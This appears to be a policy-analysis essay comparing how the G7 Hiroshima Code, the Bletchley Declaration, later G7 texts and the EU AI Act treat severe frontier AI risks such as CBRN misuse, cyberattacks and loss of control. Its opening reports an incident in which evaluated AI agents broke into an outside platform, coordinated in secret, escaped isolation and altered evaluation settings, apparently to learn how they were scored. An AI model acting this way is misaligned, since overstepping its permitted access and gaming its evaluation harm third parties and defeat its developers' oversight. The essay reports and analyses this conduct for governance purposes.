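In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. Five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers and changed evaluation settings, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

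| What the agents did | Nearest passage in the Code | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into an outside platform | Action 1, offensive cyber capabilities | Good |
| Communicated and worked together | Action 1, "system interaction and tool use" | Partial, since the examples concern physical systems and infrastructure |
| Got around their isolation | Action 1, testing in "secure environments" | Good, but as a duty for the developer and not as a risk on the list |
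| Changed evaluation settings | Action 6, security controls | Weak, since the examples concern theft, leaks and disloyal staff |

The self-replication item would have added little, because the reported conduct was hacking and coordination, not copying. The cyber item fits the break-in, but OpenAI was already paying attention to that risk, and the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test when they attacked Hugging Face. A developer could have followed the cyber item carefully without asking whether the agents would stay within the limits of the test.

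The incident fell short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because OpenAI regained control. But AI systems still acted against their developer's restrictions for a purpose nobody had given them. An item on evasion of human oversight, like the one in Biden's order, would have described this more directly than anything on the G7 list. It would also have given developers a reason to check how the agents behaved when they met a restriction before running a large test of hacking skills.

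## The Bletchley Park summit compared with the Hiroshima process

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the main text of the AI Safety Summit that Britain had called at Bletchley Park to discuss frontier AI. The declaration mentions "unintended issues of control", while the Code of Conduct that the G7 had published two days earlier leaves out loss of control. Eight of the declaration's 29 supporters, the G7 countries and the EU, had just negotiated the Code.

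The same governments endorsed two texts on severe AI risks within three days, one for developers and one mainly for states.

### How Britain came to call the summit

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the idea of a global AI summit to 2018, before ChatGPT existed, when a House of Lords committee proposed one in London on the ethical use of AI. The committee considered the real risks of AI "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines.

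On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. They also met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that month, discussed how severe the danger was, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one in June. He also redirected a government task force on foundation models toward safety and put it under Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur who had warned against a race to build ever more powerful AI.

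The G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima process on 20 May, ten days before the statement on extinction, and asked for discussions of generative AI. The two projects began within weeks of each other, but fear of extreme harm is documented only in the origins of the British one.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a paper on the scope of the event, concentrates on two kinds of risk. One is misuse, such as help with biological attacks, cyberattacks or interference with critical systems. The other is loss of control over advanced systems. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to "existing international processes" and to each country's own policies, though it added that it did not want to minimize them. It set five objectives:

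1. A shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action.
2. A process for international collaboration on frontier safety.
3. Measures that individual organizations should take.
4. Areas for joint research, including how to evaluate models and develop standards.
5. Examples of how safe development lets people use AI for good around the world.

The British government published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI on 25 October and a guide to safety practices for developers on 27 October. Seven companies published their own safety policies the same day. They were the same seven that had made the White House commitments in July, so the British summit also drew on what the Americans had already arranged with the industry.

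### What happened over the two days

About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They included ministers, researchers, campaigners and executives from American, European and Asian companies, including China's Alibaba and Tencent. Few heads of government came. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reported that Italy's Giorgia Meloni was the only other G7 leader there. Kishida took part online.

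On the first day, participants met in roundtables. One dealt entirely with loss of control over frontier AI, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023). The summaries also conclude that if a model anyone can download turns out to have dangerous capabilities, its developer cannot withdraw it. The G7 did not address this problem in the Code.

Not all participants shared Britain's priorities. They recognized misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing, but some suggested that wider social effects might also be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. Many wanted governments to deal with both kinds of risk at once.

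Some proposals went much further than anything in the Code, and the participants put them off to later summits:

- Governments could presume that a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe, either for all current models or for those above a certain level of capability.
- Governments could test models early in training, before the developer has a finished product.
- Any AI in critical infrastructure could have an infallible off switch.
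- Governments could set standards for how often a system may fail or surprise its operators.

Japan's contribution on the risks themselves seems to have been modest. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023) reports that Komori attended a ministerial meeting whose agenda included a common understanding of frontier risks. He told the meeting about VoiceTra, a translation app. The app was relevant because the agenda also covered the opportunities of AI, but a ministry preoccupied with frontier safety would probably have chosen a different example for its press release.

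### What the governments declared

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with the benefits of AI. The signatories then list everyday concerns, including fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content, and call them all critically important. They turn to the "frontier" only after that, and define it as highly capable general-purpose models, and some specialized ones, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day.

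The Bletchley Declaration warns of substantial risks from intentional misuse of the models and from problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system would not do what people wanted. It describes the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The Hiroshima Code of Conduct contains no equally plain statement about very large accidents.

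The Bletchley declaration is much less specific than the Hiroshima Code about how catastrophic harm might come about. It names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and adds disinformation as a risk that frontier AI might amplify. It does not mention chemical or nuclear weapons, critical infrastructure, or models that copy themselves. An engineer would learn from the declaration that governments feared a catastrophe, but not which tests to run. The Code provides a usable list of subjects for testing, though it gives hardly any sense of how bad the worst outcome could be.

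This difference is partly due to the texts' purposes. The G7 wanted developers to act, so it had to name particular dangers. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU needed a statement of shared concern that both the United States and China could accept, and they could use a general word such as "biotechnology" without taking a view on who might be building what. The signatories did give developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, through testing and other measures, but left the details to later work.

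### Testing, an institute and a scientific report

In addition to the declaration, the summit included a smaller meeting on 2 November about government tests of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU as participants: all the G7 members, plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore. Executives of American and European companies also attended. China is not on the list, but Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* reported that, according to the Chinese science ministry, its vice minister attended a senior meeting that day. It also reported that Britain had not named China among the "like-minded" participants and that the vice minister was not in the group photograph.

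Britain summarized the outcome as an agreement on "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". In the weaker wording of the statement itself, the governments recognized "their increasing role" in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models, and planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". Tests should take place before and after release and cover national security, public safety and serious harm to society. The statement gives governments no power to stop a release if a model does badly.

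Even so, the participants addressed a gap in the Code, in which the G7 had asked for independent external tests without naming a tester. Britain now had a tester in its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which grew out of Hogarth's task force, with £100 million of public money. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, later said that the institute starts large-scale tests as soon as the company gives it access to a model. Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the institute as the blueprint for a growing network of similar bodies in other countries.

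The countries at the summit also welcomed a British plan for a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Britain asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing group, with advisers from the participating countries. The team released an interim version at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and the full report at the French summit in February 2025. The 2026 edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, focuses more narrowly on the frontier and comes close to the limits Britain set in its scope paper more than two years earlier.

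At Seoul, companies promised to write and follow safety frameworks that would keep the risks of their frontier models tolerable. Ritchie and colleagues list OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI among the signatories. Governments planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations" (quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025), and hoped to have proposals before the French summit. The G7 had set no threshold in the Code. China did not sign the Seoul Declaration but returned to sign the statement at the French summit.

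The summits did not focus only on frontier AI either. France organized its meeting around public goods, jobs, culture, safety and global governance. Before that meeting, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, urged the organizers to keep advanced AI as the core subject because, they argued, no other forum concentrates on the most capable systems. Their group included Bengio and people from Google DeepMind, and the organizers of earlier summits took part in their workshop, so they had some stake in the series. Their claim about other forums still fairly describes the G7, which listed frontier risks but had no regular meeting about them.

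### The two processes side by side

| | Hiroshima process, October 2023 | Bletchley Park summit |
|---|---|---|
| Original purpose | Discussions of generative AI | International action on frontier AI safety |
| Members | Seven countries and the EU | 28 countries and the EU, including China |
| Main audience | Developers | Governments |
| Name for the models | "Advanced AI systems" | "Frontier" AI |
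| Worst harm described | A chain reaction affecting up to "an entire city", sector or community | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Severe dangers named | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, self-replication, chain reactions | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, "issues of control" |
| Share of text describing severe risks | About 6% of the Code | About 16% of the declaration |
| New institutions | None | British safety institute, international scientific report, series of summits |

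The percentages come from a rough word count. Five of the seven items on the G7's risk list concern severe harm, and together they take up about 140 of the Code's 2,350 words. The declaration's paragraph on frontier risks takes up about 180 of its 1,130 words. Including the passages on what governments and developers should do about frontier AI raises the declaration's share to about 45%.

The comparison is a little unfair to the G7, because much of the rest of the Code, such as the actions on securing model weights and sharing information about dangerous capabilities, would also help against severe risks. But those actions apply just as well to ordinary commercial and social problems, and the G7 did not single out severe risks when it wrote them.

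The row on institutions is more telling because funding a laboratory to test for self-replication is a greater commitment than accepting a sentence about it, which requires no spending. Britain funded such a laboratory, while the G7 gave its follow-up work to ministers, the OECD and GPAI.

The 2024 report *Securing the Future of GenAI* makes one of the few direct scholarly comparisons. It describes the Code and the declaration together as a "call to arms" in response to generative and general-purpose AI, and the declaration as distinctive for its emphasis on frontier risks. This is accurate about the declaration's vocabulary but could mislead readers about the contents, since the Code has the more detailed list of frontier dangers.

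Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe the G7's work quite differently. They present the policy package that includes the Code as being about human-centered design, individual rights and trust. The Code also mentions nuclear weapons, which a reader would not expect from their description.

### How each process referred to the other

On 30 October, the G7 leaders issued a short statement with the Code attached. They called on developers to commit to the Code, told ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year and promised to consult developing countries. They ended by saying they looked forward to the British summit, but did not explain how its work would relate to their own. The statement does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or control.

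The declaration does not name the G7 or the Hiroshima process. Its signatories only noted "the relevance of cooperation, where appropriate," on common principles and codes of conduct. Most of them, including China and India, had not helped write the G7's Code, which may be why they went no further.

Britain acknowledged the connection more openly in its own documents. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) describes the new scientific network as complementing work at the G7, the OECD and elsewhere. The government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement* lists the Hiroshima process among the groups the government had consulted.

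The chair's summary refers to the Hiroshima process twice, and the two references give different impressions of its scope. In a section on present-day harms, the UK government wrote that G7 members had noted the process's projects, including work on disinformation and election integrity, as well as a planned "Global Challenge to Build Trust in the Age of Generative AI". Read alone, this passage suggests that the Hiroshima process dealt with disinformation and the Bletchley summit with catastrophic risks.

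The other reference comes near the end, in a section on standards and compatible rules. Britain and other countries welcomed the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct. Participants expected the two texts to set a "baseline for developers at the forefront of AI" and hoped to build on them. The summit's chair therefore connected the Code to the developers the summit was about. However, the passage does not mention the risk list, and a baseline could equally mean watermarks and transparency reports.

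Japan used the occasion to promote its own process. The Japan Times (2023) reports that Kishida referred to the G7 statement in his online remarks and announced that the policy framework would be ready by the end of the year. The Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024) adds that he wanted to work closely on international rules with efforts like the summit. Komori also discussed the next steps for Hiroshima, among other subjects, with British, Italian, American and Australian officials. Italy was about to take over the G7 presidency. The American official was Nathaniel Fick, who told the Senate two weeks later how much of the Code came from the White House commitments.

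### Rivalry, and the invitation to China

Journalists wrote a lot about competition that week. The Egyptian Gazette's *Britain brings together political and tech leaders to talk AI* reported doubts about how much influence Britain could have while the United States, the G7 and the EU pursued their own initiatives, some of them well advanced.

The best-documented rivalry was between Britain and the United States. A week before the summit, Sunak had announced the "world's first AI safety institute". On the summit's first day, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced that the United States would have one too, and Vice President Harris gave a speech at another venue on American policy. Raimondo told the summit that countries must work together but "will compete as nations". Anand Menon, who directs a British think tank, told Bloomberg that the Americans had "cut across the summit".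 A British official replied that Washington had told London about its institute months before, and an American official said that the two governments had worked very closely on the announcements.

The G7 published its Code two days before the summit, but probably not to pre-empt it. Fick later praised the G7 for having acted before the summit, but the leaders had set their end-of-year deadline before Sunak announced his plans, and Britain helped to negotiate the Code. The British government could have objected during the talks if it had seen the timing as hostile, and there is no report that it did.

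Inviting China was more sensitive. Ritchie and colleagues recount that hawks in Sunak's party opposed the invitation, but his team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) pointed out that the invitation was in tension with expectations that Britain would align with American policy toward Beijing. In August, The Asia Business Daily's *Will the AI Summit in the UK this Fall Take Place* relayed an account of an internal British debate, according to which allies were likely to oppose sharing AI information with China.

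The evidence that Japan was one of these reluctant allies is thin. Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, an unsigned summary of a news report, refers to resistance from Japan, the United States and the EU, but attributes no statement to a Japanese official. Japanese resistance is plausible because Japan was leading a process among democracies that China could not join, and a summit that included China could more credibly claim to speak for the world. But all three supposed objectors took part in the summit and joined the same declaration as China.

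Even if the report is accurate, it concerns who should attend. It is not evidence that Japan took frontier risks less seriously than Britain did, because a government could fear AI-designed pathogens and still not want to discuss them with China. The meeting of like-minded participants on 2 November suggests that Britain found a way to accommodate both views.

Carnegie Endowment (2023) was less worried about the overlap. It described the summit, the G7's Code and a new United Nations panel as efforts that policymakers were discussing how to combine. It also considered the relationships formed around Bletchley arguably as important as the announcements. Many of the digital ministers there were the first in their countries to hold such a post, and were meeting for the first time.

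### Did concern about frontier safety drive both?

One reason to think the two texts had a common motive is that every G7 member accepted both within three days and took part in the session on state testing. The severe dangers also overlap, since both texts include biological and cyber risks, and self-replication is one of the main ways a system could escape control. In the Code, the G7 also extended the severe part of the American list, which suggests that its negotiators wanted more than to please Washington, since they could have done that by copying the list.

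The British government also links the two processes directly, because it was preparing a summit on catastrophic misuse while it negotiated the Code. Its officials would have noticed any contradiction between the two.

All this is good evidence that G7 governments took frontier risks seriously by the autumn of 2023, but weaker evidence about why they were running the Hiroshima process. The leaders had not asked for work on such risks in May, and their governments had put disinformation first when Japan asked for their concerns. When Sunak arrived at the summit on its second day, he told reporters there was a case that AI "may pose risks on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war". He was one of the G7 leaders, but their statement three days earlier had included nothing comparable.

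### Did the G7 import the severe risks into a process about something else?

On this view, the Hiroshima process was always about generative AI, and the frontier items came with the White House text that the drafters used. The strongest evidence is that the items closely follow the wording of the American list and appear under a single action of the Code. The leaders also did not mention them in the statement that presented the Code, as they surely would have if the items had been the main purpose of the process.

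People close to the process did not describe it as a response to catastrophic risk either. *G7 reaches basic agreement on generative AI development guidelines* (2023), a *Yomiuri Shimbun* report carried by Asia News Network on 19 October, called the draft a set of guidelines for developers of generative AI. Its sources highlighted copyright protection and measures to reduce risks during development. The projects that G7 members mentioned at Bletchley were about disinformation and trust.

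The G7 borrowed from the American list but did not copy it uncritically. The main evidence is that it added items such as the chain reaction. The October draft's phrase about "harmful model capabilities" also suggests this.

### Did the governments divide the work on purpose?

Unlike the others, this explanation is set out in a government document. In its scope paper, the UK government listed the Hiroshima process among efforts on "other risks and harms", reserved misuse and loss of control for the summit, and wanted the summit to be "complementary and not duplicative". CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* reports that British officials also presented the need for a specific conversation on frontier models in the context of existing dialogues such as Hiroshima.

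Japan used similar language at the next summit, in Seoul. *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, published by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, records that Kishida called the summit's initiatives and the Hiroshima process "complementary to one another". He added that deeper international discussions of AI safety were essential to getting developers to implement the Code.

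But diplomats routinely call overlapping projects complementary, and the division by type of risk no longer held once the G7 published the Code. By 31 October, when Britain last updated its scope paper, the G7 had published a list that included biological weapons, cyberattacks and interference with critical infrastructure, the kinds of misuse that Britain had assigned to the summit. The plan to divide the risks also cannot date from the start of the Hiroshima process, because the G7 leaders set up the process before Sunak announced a summit.

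A division by task fits the evidence better. In the same paper, Britain welcomed its partners' work on voluntary measures that companies could adopt quickly "on an interim basis" while understanding of the technology improved. The G7 would give developers something to follow at once, and the summit would bring governments together to find out how dangerous the models were and how to test them. The chair's description of the Code as a baseline for frontier developers and Kishida's remark in Seoul both fit this arrangement. The tasks still overlapped somewhat, since one of the summit's five objectives was to identify measures for individual organizations, and Britain published its own guide to safety practices three days before the Code.

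No published G7 text assigns frontier risks to the Bletchley summit, so the evidence for an agreed division comes mostly from the British side and from what Kishida said six months after the summit. Such a division is compatible with the G7's adoption of the American list, because governments could have intended the Hiroshima process for general guidance on generative AI, expected Bletchley to deal with frontier risks, and still accepted a ready-made set of severe risks when the Americans offered it.

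## What the G7 did with these risks from December 2023 to 2026

A month after the Bletchley Park summit, the G7 digital ministers completed the policy framework for the Hiroshima process and chose the joint projects to go with it. None of the projects concerned CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or control over AI systems. In 2025 the G7 leaders wrote mainly about growth and adoption. Their ministers addressed the risks of weapons and cyberattacks again in May 2026, and the French chair added loss of control over AI systems that October.

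### The December 2023 framework

On 1 December 2023, the G7 ministers supplemented their existing texts with a list of joint projects and a version of the principles for "all AI actors", including people who only use advanced AI (G7, 2023).

The ministers acknowledged that only developers could follow some of the eleven existing principles. In the new annex, they printed only the principles' headings, leaving out Principle 4's phrase about dangerous capabilities, but they encouraged everyone to read the full original.

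The new twelfth principle is mainly about digital literacy and uses disinformation as its example. The ministers also included encouragement for AI actors to share information on "emerging risks and vulnerabilities", a phrase that could cover a newly discovered weapons capability but does not mention one.

Disinformation was a sensible example for this audience. A school that uses a chatbot cannot test whether the model helps people make nerve agents, but its teachers can learn to recognize a forged video. The twelfth principle is therefore weak evidence that the ministers cared less about weapons. Their choice of projects is better evidence, because there they were deciding what to work on:

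- The Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI, led by the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, to test ideas for promoting trust and countering disinformation.
- Projects on generative AI in support of the Hiroshima process, including some at a planned GPAI center in Tokyo.
- An arrangement between the United States and the EU on AI research for the public good.
- A partnership of American, British and Canadian donors on AI for development.

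The ministers expected the project work to help evaluate two techniques in particular: tracing content to its originator and labeling AI-generated content. Neither technique would stop a model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

The list was open-ended, and the 2024 work plan allowed for "other challenges" after disinformation and transparency. The ministers planned to promote their work through the OECD, GPAI and the United Nations. They did not mention the Bletchley summit, so the list does not show whether they deliberately left severe risks to the summit or just kept to the subjects they had raised that summer.

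### Italy in 2024 and Canada in 2025

Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, describes the G7 texts from Italy's presidency as addressing both risks and benefits. The labor ministers' action plan for AI at work repeatedly mentions risks, and even a policy paper on tourism has several pages on them. However, none of the Italian examples Kraus gives concerns CBRN misuse, AI-assisted hacking or loss of control.

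The closest the G7 came to addressing catastrophic risks in 2024 was a speech by a guest, Pope Francis, who told the leaders at their summit in Apulia that they should ban lethal autonomous weapons. Such weapons could cause great harm, but armies would build and use them deliberately, so they are a different problem from a commercial model that helps a terrorist. The G7's main addition to the Hiroshima process that year was to request the reporting framework.

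In June 2025 the G7 leaders met in Kananaskis, Canada, and issued a statement on "AI for prosperity" (G7, 2025). They wanted to speed up the adoption of "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI" that would benefit people and promote national security. Kraus found that the statement does not contain the word "safety". The leaders' main worries were the strain on power grids and the "risks of disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution", meaning that some people or countries might miss out on AI. They did not mention AI-assisted biological threats.

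The chair's summary of the G7 summit also describes the AI commitments in terms of adoption, energy and closing digital divides. Shamir and Khullar (2025), two RAND Europe analysts, write in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that the main initiatives were a challenge to speed up the use of AI in government and a roadmap for small and medium-sized companies. They would have preferred joint research on dangerous capabilities, shared intelligence on AI-enabled attacks, and a disclosure process, building on the Code, for AI companies.

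The G7's industry and digital ministers met in Montréal in December 2025 to discuss competitiveness and prosperity. The AI passage of their declaration, which Japan's communications ministry published in translation, is headed "AI for growth" and opens with efficiency, productivity and wide adoption (G7, 2025).

Two groups of specialists worked on cyber risk elsewhere in the G7. In October 2025 the G7 CEG (2025), a group of cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators, encouraged governments to address the cybersecurity risks of generative AI and AI agents. The other group, made up of the members' cybersecurity agencies, worked on an inventory of the components of AI systems, which the G7 (2026) published the following May. The inventory should help people find flaws in an AI system quickly. It protects AI systems against attackers, whereas the Code's cyber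 item is mainly about protecting against attacks that use AI.

### France in 2026

At their meeting in Paris on 29 May, the G7's digital ministers (2026) recognized that malicious actors might misuse AI for cyberattacks and for "the development of chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". They left out nuclear risks, as the White House had in July 2023. The ministers also mentioned risks from design flaws and security vulnerabilities, but not self-replication or loss of control.

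The ministers wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to these dangers, and planned to discuss with the OECD and members of an international network of government testing institutes how to make risk assessments easier to compare. Their declaration names weapons and hacking but does not contain the words "bias" or "disinformation", although disinformation had worried their governments most in 2023. The ministers did, however, plan to share methods for detecting AI-generated content that people use to deceive or defraud others.

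The leaders met in Evian from 15 to 17 June. Three days before the summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models, citing national security, and Anthropic shut them down worldwide without notice (Bitter, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, 2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders at the summit for a working session on access to frontier models and on threats to national security, including cyberterrorism. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models.

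The leaders published much less than this agenda might suggest. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss AI's opportunities and risks, including its effects on finance, productivity and jobs. They also asked the cyber expert group to share more information and identify good practices. The statement does not mention CBRN misuse or loss of control.

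Another G7 text from Evian is about protecting children online, and the AI risk it describes is harm to young people who talk to chatbots. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto gave the summit a B− on a goal for safe and reliable AI, based on the chatbot passage, and a B for international cooperation on assessing AI risks, based on the paragraph for finance ministers.

The discussion changed in the autumn, amid what BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) called global alarm over warnings about AI's risks to humans. On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release. Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested modeling such a body on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system.

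On 20 October the digital ministers met online, and the French chair issued a statement on the security of frontier AI. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports its contents from the Japanese government's provisional translation. The chair described two groups of risks. One arises from cybersecurity problems and from unintended behavior that could lead to loss of control. The other is misuse by malicious actors, for which the chair gave the same examples as in May. The ministers discussed what developers could do about these risks at every stage, including before release, and the chair called for a coordinated approach to sharing information on risks and incidents.

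This went considerably further than the 2023 Code, which omits loss of control. But a chair's statement is weaker evidence of agreement than a declaration that all the ministers adopt. US participation in the meeting does not show that the United States approved every phrase.

| Text | CBRN misuse | Cyberattacks using AI | Loss of control | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers' new principle and projects, December 2023 | No | No | No | Yes |
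| Ministers' declaration, May 2026 | Yes, without nuclear | Yes | No | Not by name |
| Leaders' growth statement, June 2026 | No | Only through a task for cyber experts | No | No |
| French chair's statement, October 2026, as reported by 春夏冬 | Yes, without nuclear | Yes | Yes | No |

Canada and France went further outside the G7 by signing a declaration on 9 November with four other countries and several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a focus on cyber and CBRN misuse and on "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The signatories cited the Hiroshima process as part of the groundwork. None of the other five G7 countries was among the first signatories, although the declaration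 remained open to new ones.

### Has the G7 revised the Code?

The G7 appears never to have revised the Code of Conduct, so the risk list is still the one from October 2023. In December 2023 the ministers promised to keep the principles and the Code "reviewed and updated as necessary", with continuing consultations, so that they would stay fit for a rapidly changing technology. The Paris meeting of May 2026 was a natural occasion to announce a new version, but the ministers praised a revised reporting framework and did not mention a revised Code.

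The G7 focused instead on recruiting more participants. By August 2026, a group of countries supporting the process had 70 members, including the EU, according to 春夏冬. Japan's communications minister told the October meeting that the process should respond nimbly to new risks. Adding loss of control to the list would be an obvious way to do that, since the chair's statement already had suitable wording.

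There are reasons not to revise the voluntary Code. Companies have built their policies and reports around its eleven actions, and developers can already test for risks it does not name. Revision would also let governments remove risks from the text. Kraus points out that the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan criticized "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas", and that the G7 Code includes misinformation and climate change, both of which the administration wanted to delete from American guidance on AI risk. A government that wanted to add loss of control might have had to accept the removal of disinformation in return.

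### Did the G7 retreat from safety?

Kraus argues that it did, and treats the Kananaskis statement as part of a wider shift among liberal democracies. Other signs include the renaming of the British and American safety institutes, the EU's withdrawal of a proposed AI liability law, and a NATO plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months. Kraus attributes much of this shift to the Trump administration, which saw AI rules as a threat to American companies and "AI safety" as a cover for left-wing social policy. But France was already resisting strict European rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Trump's election, partly to protect the French start-up Mistral.

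Shamir and Khullar add a different explanation. They argue that as models became more capable, governments had more to gain from using them, competed to do so, and became less interested in common rules.

Counts of AI commitments are a limited guide to how the G7 treated these risks. The G7 Research Group found six at the leaders' summit of 2023, 25 in 2024 and 47 in 2025, and judged that Canada had deliberately shifted the emphasis away from risk at the 2025 summit in Kananaskis. The group compared Kananaskis with the 2018 summit in Charlevoix, where 21 of 24 AI commitments dealt with risks. Trump attended both, which makes it harder to attribute the change to him alone. However, eight of the 24 Charlevoix commitments promoted gender equality, so the group's idea of risk is much broader than catastrophe, and Kraus reads the Charlevoix text as mainly about benefits.

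A defender of the G7 could reply that governments had moved severe risks to people better equipped to handle them. Testing a model for biological knowledge requires secret information and specialist staff, which a digital ministry does not have. The British institute's change of name supports this reply as well as Kraus's argument, because the institute kept its work on severe harms while announcing that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In October 2026 the British Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promised that the two countries' institutes would share more information on frontier risks, coordinate evaluations and possibly exchange staff. Kraus knew of earlier cooperation of this kind but considered it increasingly the exception.

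The G7's leaders did retreat from severe risks in their 2025 language. It is much harder to show that the G7 abandoned work on these risks, because its ministers had chosen no projects on them in December 2023, when Biden was president and safety was a popular topic. The 2026 texts are also evidence against a lasting retreat. With Trump in office, the ministers named cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological misuse, and no longer mentioned disinformation or bias.

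The argument about specialist channels is strongest for cyber risk. In October 2026 the French chair listed four existing G7 groups that could coordinate on frontier AI. One belongs to the digital ministers, and the other three deal with cybersecurity, finance or foreign policy on cyber matters. None is specifically for biological weapons or loss of control. The ministers considered a high-level group to connect these channels, including during serious, fast-moving incidents, but did not decide to create it.

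## The list in European law

The G7 did not revise its risk list, but EU lawmakers copied most of it into a binding law, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). They adopted the Act on 13 June 2024, less than eight months after the Code of Conduct came out. The list is in recital 110, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain the lawmakers' reasons and come before the articles.

### Recital 110 beside the earlier texts

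Recital 110 contains two lists. The first covers broad kinds of harm, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, threats to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The lawmakers introduced the second by writing that "international approaches have so far identified" a need to pay attention to further risks, but they did not name those approaches.

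The table compares this second list, as the European Commission publishes it, with the closest passages in the Bletchley Declaration and the G7 Code. The last column shows what the White House included in its own test list in July 2023.

| Recital 110 | Closest earlier text | What the EU changed | White House test list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Bletchley Declaration | Nothing | Absent |
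| CBRN risks, including "weapons development, design acquisition, or use" | G7 Code, item 1 | Dropped non-state actors | Present, without nuclear risks and with a comma after "design" |
| "offensive cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | G7 Code, item 2 | Dropped the reminder about defensive uses | Present, without "offensive" |
| "interaction and tool use", including interference with critical infrastructure | G7 Code, item 3 | Dropped the heading on health and safety | Present, without critical infrastructure |
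| "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | G7 Code, item 4 | Nothing | Present, without training other models |
| "harmful bias and discrimination" | G7 Code, item 5 | Dropped breaches of the law | Present |
| "the facilitation of disinformation or harming privacy" | G7 Code, item 6 | Put the examples before the threat to democratic values | Absent |
| A chain reaction affecting "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community" | G7 Code, item 7 | Nothing | Absent |

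The EU text includes all seven G7 items in the same order. The best evidence of copying is that both texts are missing the comma in "design acquisition". The EU text also keeps the odd phrase "domain activity". When the EU drafters rearranged the cyber item, they introduced a new error by dropping "which" from "the ways in which vulnerability discovery".

The first phrase covers loss of control, the largest omission from the G7 list. The EU drafters took the subject from the Bletchley Declaration and listed it before everything they took from the G7.

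### What a recital does

Recitals do not bind anyone on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The Commission therefore cannot fine a company for ignoring recital 110, though it can cite the recital to argue about what an article means.

Suppose a company refuses to test for self-replication because no article of the Act mentions it. The Commission could answer that lawmakers named self-replication in recital 110 while discussing systemic risks, so they must have thought it could be one. The company could still argue that its own model is too weak to pose the risk, and the recital would not settle that.

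The wording also leaves some room for dispute, because the lawmakers reported what others had identified, which is more cautious than declaring each item a systemic risk.

### Systemic risk and the duties attached to it

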